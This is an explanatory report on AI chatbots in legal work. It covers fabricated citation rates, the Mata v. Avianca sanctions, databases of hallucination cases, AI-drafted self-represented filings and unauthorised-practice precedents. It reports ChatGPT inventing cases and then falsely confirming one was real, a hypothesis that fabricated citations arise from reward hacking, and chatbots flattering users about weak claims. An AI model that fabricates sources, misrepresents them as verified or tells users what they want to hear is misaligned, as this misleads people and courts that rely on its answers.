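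Letting a model say it is unsure does not always prevent fabrication either. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) posed 120 questions about Saudi and European data protection law, in Arabic and English, and let the models answer that they were unsure or that no such article existed. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B still had a fabrication rate of 24%, which counts answers that named a real but wrong article.

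*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) suggests that training may be part of the reason models invent citations. Developers train models to give answers that raters prefer. A rater who does not look up the citations cannot tell a real one from an invented one, so training may reward answers that merely look well supported. If so, bigger models will not fix the problem unless developers also check citations during training. This is still a hypothesis, which the paper proposes to test by comparing versions of the same model before and after each stage of training.

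Where the law consists of numbered articles, models rarely cite provisions that don't exist. Manrique and colleagues had a language model classify 5,140 citations in the Colombian answers. It classed 53.2% as correct, 45.2% as citing a real provision that did not support the claim, and 1.6% as citing a provision that did not exist. Almost any low number matches some article in a long statute, so a wrong guess usually matches a real provision. GPT-5.4 got 90.3% of its citations right, while the worst model got 23.1%.

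### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

Retrieval makes a model less likely to invent cases because it can copy a case's name and number from a real document. The case will usually exist, but it may not be the right one, and the model may misread it.

Errors can start with the search, because it typically looks for similar wording. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It returned *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by a different judge, probably because the names were similar.

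The search can also find a relevant passage that describes outdated law. When asked about abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2022. It cited a real case that no court had overturned, but that case described the old test.

Even with the right document, a model can mistake one side's argument for the court's decision. Westlaw's tool reported that a court had recognised players' rights in what they created in the game Second Life, but the court was only describing an announcement by the company that ran the game.

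Poor search results contributed to 47% of the hallucinations by Lexis+ AI, while mistakes in reasoning contributed to 61% of Westlaw's. A better search engine would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI much more than Westlaw.

Lexis+ AI wrongly explained the "equity clean-up doctrine" as a rule that courts turn away someone who has acted in bad faith, and cited *EEOC v. Recruit U.S.A.*, a federal appeals decision from 1991. The clean-up doctrine lets a court that is hearing a request for a remedy such as an injunction also decide the related legal claims. The rule about bad faith is the "clean hands" doctrine, which is the one *Recruit* discusses. A person without legal training who looked up the case would find a real decision about bad faith and would probably conclude that the citation was sound.

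### Whether the source supports the claim in this case

Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, argue that tests of legal AI should check whether each source justifies the claim it is cited for, which they call legal warrant. The source must exist and support the claim. It must also apply in the court and at the stage of the case in question, be in force on the relevant date, and have the legal standing the answer gives it. For example, a dissenting judge's opinion is a real source, but an answer should not present it as the law.

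Someone who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs might ask a chatbot whether they have 30 days to appeal. The chatbot might say yes and cite Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That rule exists and sets a 30-day limit for appeals in civil cases, so the answer would pass an ordinary citation check. But the next paragraph, Rule 4(a)(1)(B), allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who reads the wrong answer on day 40 may give up an appeal that they still have 20 days to file.

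The same answer, with the same citation, would have been right if the opponent had been a private company, so nobody can judge whether it is correct without knowing the facts of the case.

Refusing to answer doesn't solve the problem either, because a chatbot that only recommends a lawyer leaves out a deadline it could have given. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose that it state the 60-day rule and the condition that triggers it, and ask for any missing fact that matters. This is sensible, but it brings chatbots closer to giving legal advice.

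Their proposal has little data behind it so far. They wrote 18 sample answers themselves and labelled the claims in them, which shows how the method works but not how often real models fail. It would also be expensive, since someone with legal training would have to review each important claim. Even then, lawyers may disagree where the law is unsettled. Still, the Colombian results suggest that the proposal addresses the right problem. About 97% of the faulty citations there named real law, so checking only whether the law existed would have missed nearly all of them.

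### How small error rates add up

A court filing may cite a dozen cases or more, and a single invented one can get the filer into trouble. If each citation has a probability *p* of being bad and the errors are independent, a document with *n* citations has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of containing at least one bad citation. With an error rate of 2% and 15 citations, that is 1 − 0.98^15, or about 26%.

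The table repeats the calculation for other lengths and for two of the rates that Liu and colleagues measured.

| Error rate per citation | 5 citations | 15 citations | 30 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.23% (GPT-4o, mid-2024) | 6% | 17% | 31% |
| 2% (illustration) | 10% | 26% | 45% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 29% | 64% | 87% |

Real errors are probably not independent. A model that is weak on a subject may invent several cases in one document and none in the next. Such clustering lowers the share of documents with an error but puts more errors in each affected document, on average. If 2% of citations are wrong and each document has 15, the share of documents with an error must lie between 2%, if every citation in the affected documents is wrong, and 30%, if no document has more than one error.

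Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document, which can cancel out an improvement in accuracy. If a model's error rate falls from 2% to 1% but it cites 30 cases instead of 15, the chance that a document contains at least one bad citation is still 26%.

Software can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in extracts from real briefs and asked AI agents with search tools to find them. GPT-5 caught 84% of the errors, but only 41% of its warnings were correct. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, was correct in 76% of its warnings but caught only 63% of the errors. Half of the extracts contained a planted error, and in a brief with fewer mistakes, a larger share of the warnings would be false.

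Some false alarms arose because CourtListener, the free database the agents used, is incomplete. It had no match for 132 of the genuine citations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged about two-thirds of these as hallucinated. People without a subscription to a commercial database face the same difficulty, because failing to find a case on CourtListener doesn't prove that it was invented.

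## Invented citations in court filings: from Mata v. Avianca to people without lawyers

In 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer with about 30 years' experience, could not find a case that ChatGPT had given him. He assumed it was unpublished or hard to obtain and relied on it in court anyway, but it did not exist. The lawsuit, *Mata v. Avianca*, is still the best-known example of fabricated citations. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material invented by AI, and that most of them concern people without lawyers.

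### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year time limit in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He normally worked in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from the press and family members, and thought it was a kind of "super search engine".

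Judge P. Kevin Castel's sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca* reproduces Schwartz's prompts. Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that a defendant's bankruptcy suspends the time limit. Its answer supported this in general terms but cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific holdings in federal cases and "more cases", and Castel wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up".

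One of the invented cases was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. It had a volume and page number, the names of three real judges, and a docket number that belonged to a different case. Several of the decisions it cited were also invented. The text begins as a claim over a man's death and turns into a complaint by another man who could not board an overbooked flight. Judge Castel called the opinion's legal analysis "gibberish".

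Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing after checking little more than its style. They filed it on 1 March, and two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases. Castel could not find them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. LoDuca and Schwartz handed in excerpts, most of which ChatGPT had written. Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that the case was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. The two lawyers did not admit what had happened until 25 May.

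In June 2023 Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to write to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion and enclose a copy of it. He penalised them largely for what they did after Avianca questioned the cases, not for using AI, which he said can be entirely proper. LoDuca had falsely told the court that he was on holiday to get more time. Castel wrote that the record would "look quite different" if they had owned up in March or April.

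### The Charlotin database

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions like this one. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin finds them through tips, targeted searches and software that extracts details from rulings.

The most recent breakdown by country is in a June 2026 news report, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*. The database then had 1,600 cases from 35 countries, including 1,116 from the United States, 173 from Canada, 74 from Australia and 59 from Britain. By 10 October, 1,492 of its 2,184 cases (68%) were American, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal technology vendor. Charlotin says the database covers the United States particularly well because American court records are easier to get,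 so better coverage accounts for part of the American share.

Published figures for the split between lawyers and lay people are less complete. eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren't as Bad* (2026) reports that on 18 February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, cited Charlotin's count of 239 American cases involving lawyers. An analysis by Stanford CIS (2025) had found 114 such cases. For Britain, barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) provisionally attributes 64% of entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers. The other 18% are mixed or unclear.

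The number of new cases seems to be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to November. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI models.

The decline may be smaller than it looks, because decisions often reach the database late. The database held 712 cases around the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. Adding the four figures for 2026 brings that to 2,102, but the total in November was 2,334. The extra 230 or so are presumably older decisions that Charlotin found later. If he eventually finds as many more from 2026, the fall between the first and third quarters could disappear.

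### What the count cannot show

The database covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. Charlotin says it does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in court. An invented case is included only if somebody notices it, a judge thinks it worth mentioning in a decision, and Charlotin learns of the decision. There may be nothing to record if the other side spots the problem and the filer quietly withdraws the document, or if a judge in a busy housing court rules aloud in a few minutes.

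The count also doesn't show how often filings written with AI contain invented citations, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. The large share of lay people in the 2,334 cases doesn't show that they are more careless than lawyers. Most civil cases in US state courts involve someone without a lawyer, so lay people would appear often even if they made mistakes at the same rate as lawyers. Lee gives a similar warning about the British figures.

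Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". He may be right, but the database supports this conclusion no better than it supports the alarming ones.

### How many filings AI writes

A better approach is to take a sample of all filings and look for signs of AI. Shah and Levy found AI-flagged writing in 18% of complaints by lawyers and self-represented litigants combined. Cohen-Sasson's figure for self-represented litigants alone is 13.9%. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, mistakenly writes that two recent studies found such writing in over 18% of filings by self-represented litigants.

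Shah and Levy randomly sampled 200 federal civil complaints from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT, so its false alarm rate is very low. The flagged share rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in early 2026. With only 200 complaints a year, the 2026 figure could be anywhere from about 13% to 24% because of sampling error alone.

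The complaints came from a public archive that relies on uploads, mostly by lawyers, journalists and researchers, so it underrepresents people without lawyers. If they use AI more than lawyers do, the true share across all complaints is higher than 18%.

Cohen-Sasson examined 12,842 complaints that people without lawyers had filed in civil rights cases and a group of other cases based on federal statutes. Each complaint was scored on three features that are more common in AI text: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots use often, and a varied vocabulary. Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT, so Cohen-Sasson counted only the increase over the earlier share. That increase was 13.9 percentage points for complaints in free prose and 4.3 points for those on standard court forms, which leave less room for a chatbot's style. The method gives a reasonable estimate of the total, but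 a high score is weak evidence that any one complaint was written with AI.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that Shah and Levy rely on questionable detection software and ignore other causes of self-representation, such as the economy. Neither objection is very strong. The software gave one false alarm in 800 on the kind of document in question, which is a good result, and the share of cases without lawyers barely moved during the Great Recession. The response also describes the 1,600 complaints as filings by self-represented people, the same mistake Kalish makes.

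The first figures from state courts are higher still. Stanford researchers found signs of AI writing in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection cases, in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. Ordinary detectors work poorly on legal boilerplate, so the researchers had to calibrate theirs for legal filings. Much of the AI industry is based in these two counties, so AI use in lawsuits is probably more common there than in the rest of the country.

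### More cases, but not more success

Almost all the growth in federal cases involving people without lawyers comes from plaintiffs. Shah and Levy count 39,167 cases with a self-represented plaintiff in fiscal 2025, up from an average of 19,705 a year from 2015 to 2022. The number with only a self-represented defendant fell slightly. Cases take about as long to finish as before, but in the second quarter of 2025, a case with a self-represented party produced 23.3 docket entries (filings, orders and the like) in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before ChatGPT. Cases with lawyers on both sides also produced more.

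Results for people without lawyers have hardly changed since ChatGPT came out. Among their cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before its release and 63% after. Settlements rose from 20% to 23%, and outright wins stayed below 1%.

Cohen-Sasson compares complaints from the ChatGPT period that look AI-written with others from the same period. The table covers complaints in free prose.

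| | AI-flagged | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first case in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Dismissal by the court | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case over before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff's win rate, where there was a judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

We can conclude almost nothing from the win rates, because the first is based on three wins in 47 judgments. The higher dismissal rate is statistically significant, and Cohen-Sasson offers several explanations. A chatbot can add citations without adding the specific facts that a federal complaint needs. Because drafting is easier, people may file weaker cases that they wouldn't have written up before. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, so they may persuade people that a poor claim is a good one.

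Part of the gap may be an artefact of comparing only cases that have ended. The flagged share rose over time, so flagged complaints are newer on average, and recent cases that have already ended must have ended quickly, often through early dismissal. Shah and Levy avoid this problem by following each case for 180 days, but they do not separate AI-written complaints from the rest.

More people can get something from going to court even if the success rate stays flat. Shah and Levy found that as the number of cases grew, settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to over 900, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to over 2,500. There were about five extra dismissals for every two extra settlements. Neither study measures what the settlements were worth or how much of a burden the dismissed cases were to everyone, so we can't tell whether this is a good trade.

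### Immigration courts and tribunals

Outsiders rarely see fabricated citations in US immigration courts, which are part of the Justice Department rather than the judiciary and publish very few of their decisions. If an immigration judge rejects an invented citation in an asylum seeker's filing, Charlotin will probably never hear about it, so a low count for these courts would not show that the problem is rare there.

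More information is available about immigrants' lawsuits in the ordinary federal courts. In Vermont, cases without lawyers jumped from about 45 a year to over 1,100 in fiscal 2024, according to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork*. Nearly all of the growth came from petitions asking a judge to order the immigration agency to act. Shah and Levy attribute the increase to a specific group of litigants who chose Vermont strategically, rather than to chatbots. Nationally, Cohen-Sasson found that the share of immigration cases filed without a lawyer fell by 3.7 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. Neither figure measures how many of the filings contained false citations.

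The leading British decision is *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025), in which two High Court judges ruled on two cases involving false authorities. In the first, a barrister for a homeless man had cited five cases that did not exist. In the second, a solicitor had relied on legal research that the client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 authorities were invented. The judges said that freely available chatbots such as ChatGPT could not do reliable legal research. They referred both lawyers to their regulators and warned that serious cases could lead to contempt proceedings.

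The Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration and asylum appeals, applied *Ayinde* later that year in *MS (Bangladesh)*. A barrister had cited a Court of Appeal decision that did not exist, and the tribunal referred them to the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers. The Upper Tribunal accounts for 16 of Lee's 100 entries, and the 13 most recent entries include two cases against the Home Secretary, *Barry* and *AS*. When Lee began writing about the subject in February 2025, he knew of two or three British cases and expected better technology to solve the problem.

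Lee's collection includes suspected and disputed cases, so not all of the 100 involve a proven use of AI. The Upper Tribunal also has chambers that deal with matters other than immigration.

### How courts treat lawyers and lay people

In US federal courts the basic duty is the same for everyone. Under Rule 11, "an attorney or unrepresented party" who files a document certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law, or in a serious argument for changing it. The filer must first make an inquiry that is "reasonable under the circumstances", so a judge can expect less of a layperson than of a lawyer. Federal judges must also read laypeople's filings charitably, and they often overlook technical defects.

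Most lay people who cite invented cases do not seem to pay a fine. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, from March 2026, found that US judges had ordered at least 24 self-represented litigants to pay money since the second half of 2023. That is a small share of the cases in the database. But judges had imposed more than half of those penalties since December, so they may be losing patience.

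The penalties can also be heavy. The largest was more than $66,000, awarded to the law firm Arnold & Porter in December 2025. Charlotin told Bloomberg Government that invented citations are often only one factor and that many of these people are also "vexatious litigants", who repeatedly bring baseless cases. The $66,000 is therefore a poor guide to what would happen to a first-time litigant who made one mistake and admitted it.

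Lawyers' fines are often lower than that. Marcus reports that a California lawyer had to pay $10,000 over an appeal in which ChatGPT had invented 21 of 23 quotations. Two lawyers for Mike Lindell, MyPillow's chief executive, had to pay $3,000 each over a filing that cited nonexistent cases. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge removed a lawyer from the case and ordered payment of up to $10,000 towards the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

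Lawyers usually have more to fear from a regulator, which can suspend or end their career, than from the fine. People representing themselves can lose the case, and with it a home or a job claim. A $3,000 fine is also much harder on someone who couldn't afford a lawyer.

### Disclosure rules and court guidance

Several US federal judges have ordered self-represented litigants to disclose any use of AI and certify that their citations are accurate, and some courts have banned generative AI for both lawyers and lay people, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Pro Se Advocacy in the AI Era*. There is no national rule. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit proposed a rule for its own cases that would have required all filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output, but it dropped the proposal the following year.

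Some newer rules address the citations rather than the AI tool. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a southern state's rule change this year that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". In England and Wales, official guidance says judges may ask litigants who seem to have used a chatbot what checks they made, and remind them that they are responsible for what they file.

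A duty to verify citations seems better than a duty to disclose AI use. Disclosing that a chatbot helped write a document doesn't tell the judge which citations are false. People may also not know they have used AI. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor in England, Ravinder Dhillon, had cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The case apparently came from an AI answer shown during an internet search, according to the passage quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026). A prosecutor who thinks they have only searched the web could truthfully sign a form saying they had not used a chatbot.

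Hicks explains that the Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener, offers people without a commercial legal database free tools for checking AI's legal work against real court records. These checks can still miss citations to real sources that don't support the claims they are cited for.

### People who say chatbots helped

Lynn White, the California tenant who won an eviction appeal with the help of chatbots, had lost the first round with a court-appointed lawyer. White told NBC News that using AI was "like having God up there responding to my questions". Richard Hoffmann, a New Yorker suing a former employer, said that research and drafting that took five days with AI would otherwise have taken "months and months, and multiple attorneys".

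Hoffmann's case was still going on, so that account is evidence about speed and confidence but not results. White won, but nobody can know whether the appeal would have succeeded without a chatbot. People who win are also more likely to tell a reporter. Charlotin's database has the opposite bias, since a litigant who used ChatGPT, checked every case and won would not appear in it.

Defenders of chatbots also point out that self-drafted filings were often bad before AI, and there is good evidence for this. Federal judges and clerks complained in 2011 that lay people leave out important facts. Lou and Shin also cite research from the 1980s by O'Barr and Conley, who studied small-claims courts and found that people told emotionally compelling stories that missed the legally important points. Judges were already dismissing about 60% of the quickly resolved federal cases without lawyers before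 ChatGPT was released.

The fair comparison for a chatbot's draft is what the person would have written alone, not a good lawyer's brief. A chatbot can fix the poor spelling, structure and tone that were common complaints about filings before chatbots. But it can also invent cases, and few lay people would have made up a federal appeals decision with a docket number and three judges. A fluent brief full of invented cases takes the other side much longer to answer than a rambling letter does. In one school-board dispute, a self-represented defendant filed documents with 42 "nonexistent legal authorities".

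### Evidence that would settle the question

The easiest gap to fill is how common bad citations are across all filings. Researchers could draw a random sample of filings by lawyers and by people without lawyers, from before and after ChatGPT's release, and look up every citation. This would show how often each group cites cases that don't exist or don't support the argument, including errors that no judge noticed. Liu and colleagues have shown that software can do some of the searching, though people would have to check the citations it flags.

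Finding out whether chatbots help is harder, because people choose whether to use them. A trial that offers a chatbot to only some litigants, like the one proposed earlier for eviction cases, would avoid this problem. Researchers have run such trials on help from human lawyers. Because wins are so rare, the trial should also compare missed deadlines, settlement values, sanctions, and the time judges and opponents spend on each case.

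A study of legal help from chatbots should include people who have not yet decided to sue. For some of them, the most useful answer would be that they have no case. A study that starts with filed complaints would miss that benefit, as well as anyone who gave up a good claim because of a chatbot's bad advice.

Defendants need a separate study, because nearly all of the growth that Shah and Levy measured comes from plaintiffs, who can stay out of court if their claim is weak. White, by contrast, was defending a home. A tenant or debtor who files nothing usually loses by default, so even a mediocre answer could help a great deal if it is filed on time and cites no invented cases.

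## Legal software before chatbots, and the "robot lawyer" DoNotPay

Before chatbots, people who couldn't afford a lawyer could buy a printed kit or a computer program that produced their legal papers. US courts had to decide whether the sellers were practising law without a licence, and those rulings are the closest thing to precedent for chatbots. The courts usually let anyone sell a blank form with general instructions, but objected when the seller or its software chose the form or its contents for the customer.

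### How lawyers got their monopoly

From the American Revolution to the mid-1800s, many states let almost anyone practise law. In 1842 New Hampshire gave the right to every citizen over 21, and Indiana's constitution of 1851 gave it to every voter, Kalish writes. Other states restricted who could practise, at first to protect litigants from unskilled agents. In *Robb v. Smith* (1841), the Illinois Supreme Court refused a plaintiff's brief because an unlicensed agent had signed it. The court said the licensing rule protected the litigant from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders".

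In the late 1800s lawyers did more and more of their work outside court, on business deals and paperwork, and corporations began doing some of this work without lawyers. Lawyers organised in state bar associations and campaigned against these competitors. Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services in 1917, and the Texas ban on unlicensed practice dates from the Depression, according to Government Technology.

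Courts usually describe these laws as consumer protection. In *Janson et al v. LegalZoom.com, Inc*, Judge Nanette Laughrey quotes the Missouri Supreme Court, which said in *Hulse v. Criger* (1952) that the aim was "not to protect the Bar from competition" but to protect the public from incompetent advisers. The rule in *Hulse* fits that aim imperfectly, because it let estate agents fill in standard deeds and leases for their customers if they did not charge separately for it. A badly drafted deed does the same damage whether or not the agent charges for it separately, so the ban on separate fees mainly stops people from making a business of drafting documents, as lawyers do.

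The same court gave a better reason in 1992, in a case about escrow companies, which hold the money and papers until a property sale closes. An estate agent has a financial interest in a sound sale, and so in a correct deed, but an escrow company does not. Protecting customers and protecting lawyers' trade were probably both motives throughout.

### Kits and typists

Marilyn Brumbaugh ran a secretarial business in Florida that helped people with divorce papers. In 1978 the Florida Supreme Court held that she could sell blank forms and printed explanations, and could type up forms that clients had completed. It barred her from advising clients on their options, helping them prepare the forms or correcting their "errors and omissions".

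In the same year the Missouri Supreme Court let a business sell do-it-yourself divorce kits, made up of forms and instructions, as long as the sellers gave no personal advice. A Texas appeals court was stricter, holding in 1992 that a nonlawyer's self-help manual on wills was itself unauthorised practice of law.

The Florida rule is an odd way to protect consumers, because a typist who notices a mistake has to leave it in. The court was concerned because it found that Brumbaugh's clients had trusted her to prepare the papers properly, a trust the law reserves for lawyers.

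### Quicken Family Lawyer

Parsons Technology's Quicken Family Lawyer asked users questions, picked a form and customised it, according to Quimbee's summary of *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*. The Texas committee that enforces the ban on unlicensed practice sued to stop the software's sale.

In January 1999 Judge Barefoot Sanders ruled for the committee and banned sales of the program in Texas. State law defined legal practice to include any service that required legal skill, such as preparing a will, and the judge applied that definition to software. According to Casebriefs, he reasoned that even advising someone whether to file a form takes legal skill.

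The Texas legislature quickly took up a bill to reverse the ruling, and the House Research Organization's *HB 1507 bill analysis* (1999) summarises the arguments. Supporters said that the ban violated free speech and that nobody had documented a consumer complaint about self-help materials, while complaints about licensed lawyers were common. Opponents pointed to the "cyber lawyers" in such software, videos of lawyers or actors who asked about the user's problem and gave an opinion on it. They thought a video lawyer should need the same licence as a live one. They also said that a client harmed by a bad lawyer can complain to the State Bar or sue, but someone harmed by a bad program has no such remedy.

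The new law says that selling software is not the practice of law if the product "clearly and conspicuously" states that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. In *The Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology Inc* (1999), decided in June, the Fifth Circuit cancelled the injunction because of the new law. The appeals judges did not decide whether Sanders had read the old law correctly, so a judge in a state without such an exemption could still find Sanders's reasoning persuasive.

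The Texas exemption requires only a warning label, whether or not the product works. Some critics of the bill also objected that a box could carry the required warning and still promise elsewhere to replace a lawyer.

### The bankruptcy program in *Reynoso*

In 2002 Jayson Reynoso paid $219 to use a website called the Ziinet Bankruptcy Engine for 60 days. Henry Ihejirika, who was not a lawyer, ran it through a company called Frankfort. The site said the engine "is an expert system and knows the law". It also sold access to a "Bankruptcy Vault" of loopholes and "stealth techniques", such as ways to hide a bankruptcy from credit bureaus.

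Reynoso typed in debts, income and belongings, and the program produced a full set of court forms. It selected the form for each item and chose Reynoso's exemptions, the legal grounds on which a bankrupt person keeps some property, citing a section of California law that Reynoso had never typed in. In the space for disclosing paid help, the program inserted a statement that no one had helped and that the contents came entirely from Reynoso's own research. The statement, which Reynoso was to sign under penalty of perjury, did not mention the $219. The official handling the bankruptcy noticed errors in the forms, asked about them and found out about the website.

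Judge Betty Fletcher wrote for a federal appeals court in *In Re Jayson Reynoso* (2007) that Frankfort had practised law without a licence. Its software went "far beyond" clerical work because it selected exemptions and determined where information belonged. Frankfort had also promised help comparable to that of a "top-notch bankruptcy lawyer". The court called the result "personalized — albeit automated — counsel". It upheld fines and an order to refund all fees to the company's northern California customers from the previous year.

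The court said in a footnote that it took no view on whether "software alone" would be practising law. It based its ruling on several features of the business taken together, including the boasts. The false statements in court papers also made Frankfort an unusually easy defendant to rule against. A general assistant that selected the same exemptions without promising expertise would be a harder case.

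### LegalZoom in Missouri

LegalZoom sold wills, company papers and other documents over the internet. Todd Janson paid $121.95 for a will, and two other customers paid $249 for papers to set up a company. They sued LegalZoom in Missouri for unauthorised practice of law. Customers there can recover three times what they paid, which would be about $366 for the will.

The customers' dispute with LegalZoom was about its paid service, in which users answered an online questionnaire that skipped whatever did not apply to them. Someone with no children, for example, saw no questions about leaving property to children. Software then put the answers into a template that lawyers licensed in other states had written, and removed the parts that did not apply. Employees checked spelling and consistency, fixed the page breaks and posted the document. The customers did not object to the blank forms that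 anyone could download from LegalZoom's site and fill in. They also did not claim that their documents were defective, and they had never thought they were getting legal advice.

In August 2011 Laughrey refused to end the case in LegalZoom's favour, so a jury could still have found that the company had practised law. She distinguished LegalZoom's service from a product such as the divorce kit, whose buyers had to choose the provisions themselves and knew they were responsible for getting them right. LegalZoom advertised that after a few simple questions "LegalZoom takes over".

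Her opinion gives two reasons, which have different implications for chatbots. One is that LegalZoom's service went beyond self-help "because of the role played by its human employees", who checked and corrected the files. Nobody at a chatbot company normally reads a user's draft before the user gets it, so by this reasoning a chatbot would be in a stronger legal position than LegalZoom. It would also mean that a company could reduce its legal risk by dropping a check that catches mistakes.

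Her other reason is that the program was human work. An employee had written its rules using Missouri law, so she saw little difference between the questionnaire and a lawyer who interviews a client and then drafts a will. Her reasoning could apply to any software that drafts documents, but it fits a language model less neatly. The model produces a clause for a childless person in Missouri from patterns in its training text rather than from a rule an employee wrote, so a court would have to decide whether training and releasing the model is enough human involvement.

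LegalZoom also argued that the First Amendment protected its service as speech. Laughrey rejected this argument, reasoning that Missouri was regulating conduct, the preparation of documents for a fee. However, she dismissed the claims about patent and trademark applications because federal law governs who may handle them.

No jury heard the case. Less than three weeks later, LegalZoom (2011) announced a proposed settlement that would let it stay in Missouri with some changes to its business and no admission of wrongdoing. LegalZoom also settled a long dispute with the North Carolina State Bar, agreeing to have local lawyers vet its documents and to tell customers that the templates did not replace a lawyer's advice in person, the ABA Journal reports. The bar agreed to support a clearer definition of unauthorised practice and legislation allowing interactive legal websites on similar terms.

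LegalZoom therefore stayed in business without a final ruling on whether its main product was lawful, so later developers could copy a working business model but had very little law to rely on.

### Tasks a machine could do

*Lola v. Skadden* (2015) seems to offer software companies a much more generous rule. David Lola, a lawyer hired by the hour, reviewed documents in North Carolina for the law firm Skadden and claimed overtime pay, which US law does not guarantee to lawyers who are practising law. According to Law and the Workplace's *Second Circuit Revives Contract Attorneys Misclassification Suit* (2015), Lola said the work was closely supervised and mainly involved tasks such as noting which search terms appeared in a document and sorting documents into categories.

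A federal appeals court let the claim go ahead. It wrote that someone doing tasks "that could otherwise be performed entirely by a machine" is not practising law (quoted in Above the Law's *Federal Appeals Court Says Doc Review Is NOT Real Legal Work*).

A literal reading of this would shrink lawyers' monopoly whenever software improved. Once a chatbot could draft a will, drafting wills would no longer be legal practice, for people or machines. But the decision is weak support for such a broad rule. Both sides had conceded the point at the hearing, so the judges did not have to resolve a dispute about it. The order was unpublished and does not bind later courts, and it came at an early stage of a case about whether a worker should get overtime. The machines in question were also nothing like a chatbot.

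A New York judge soon read *Lola* narrowly in *Henig v. Quinn Emanuel*. Another document reviewer had marked some documents as "key" and commented on whether others might be privileged. The judge held that this was legal practice because it took professional judgement (Law and the Workplace, *Federal Court Says Document Review by Contract Attorney Is Exempt Work*, 2016). By that standard, the Ziinet program's choice of exemptions looks like legal work even though a machine made it.

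### Where courts drew the line

The cases come from different states and did not all reach a final ruling, but together they give a rough test.

| What the seller or its software did | Case | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sold blank forms with general instructions | Missouri divorce kits, 1978 | Allowed |
| Typed up forms the client had completed | Brumbaugh, 1978 | Allowed |
| Helped clients prepare forms and corrected errors | Brumbaugh, 1978 | Legal practice |
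| Picked a form and customised it | Quicken, 1999 | Legal practice, until Texas changed the law |
| Selected exemptions and legal citations | *Reynoso*, 2007 | Legal practice, together with claims of expertise |
| Built a document from a questionnaire | LegalZoom, 2011 | Left for a jury, then settled |

The Ohio foreclosure case in the audit by Escher and colleagues drew much the same distinction. General assistants choose and tailor content for almost every drafting request, so under the older cases, much of their legal help might count as practising law without a licence.

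A serious weakness of the test is that it considers how much a product tailors its help but not how good that help is. A tenant who answers an eviction suit on a blank form may well tick the wrong defence, which a good program would prevent. Yet the test puts only the program's seller at legal risk. The best argument for the test is that people check less when someone else appears to have taken charge. That is plausible for chatbots, given how many Reddit users described acting on AI advice without mentioning any check.

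### DoNotPay's promises

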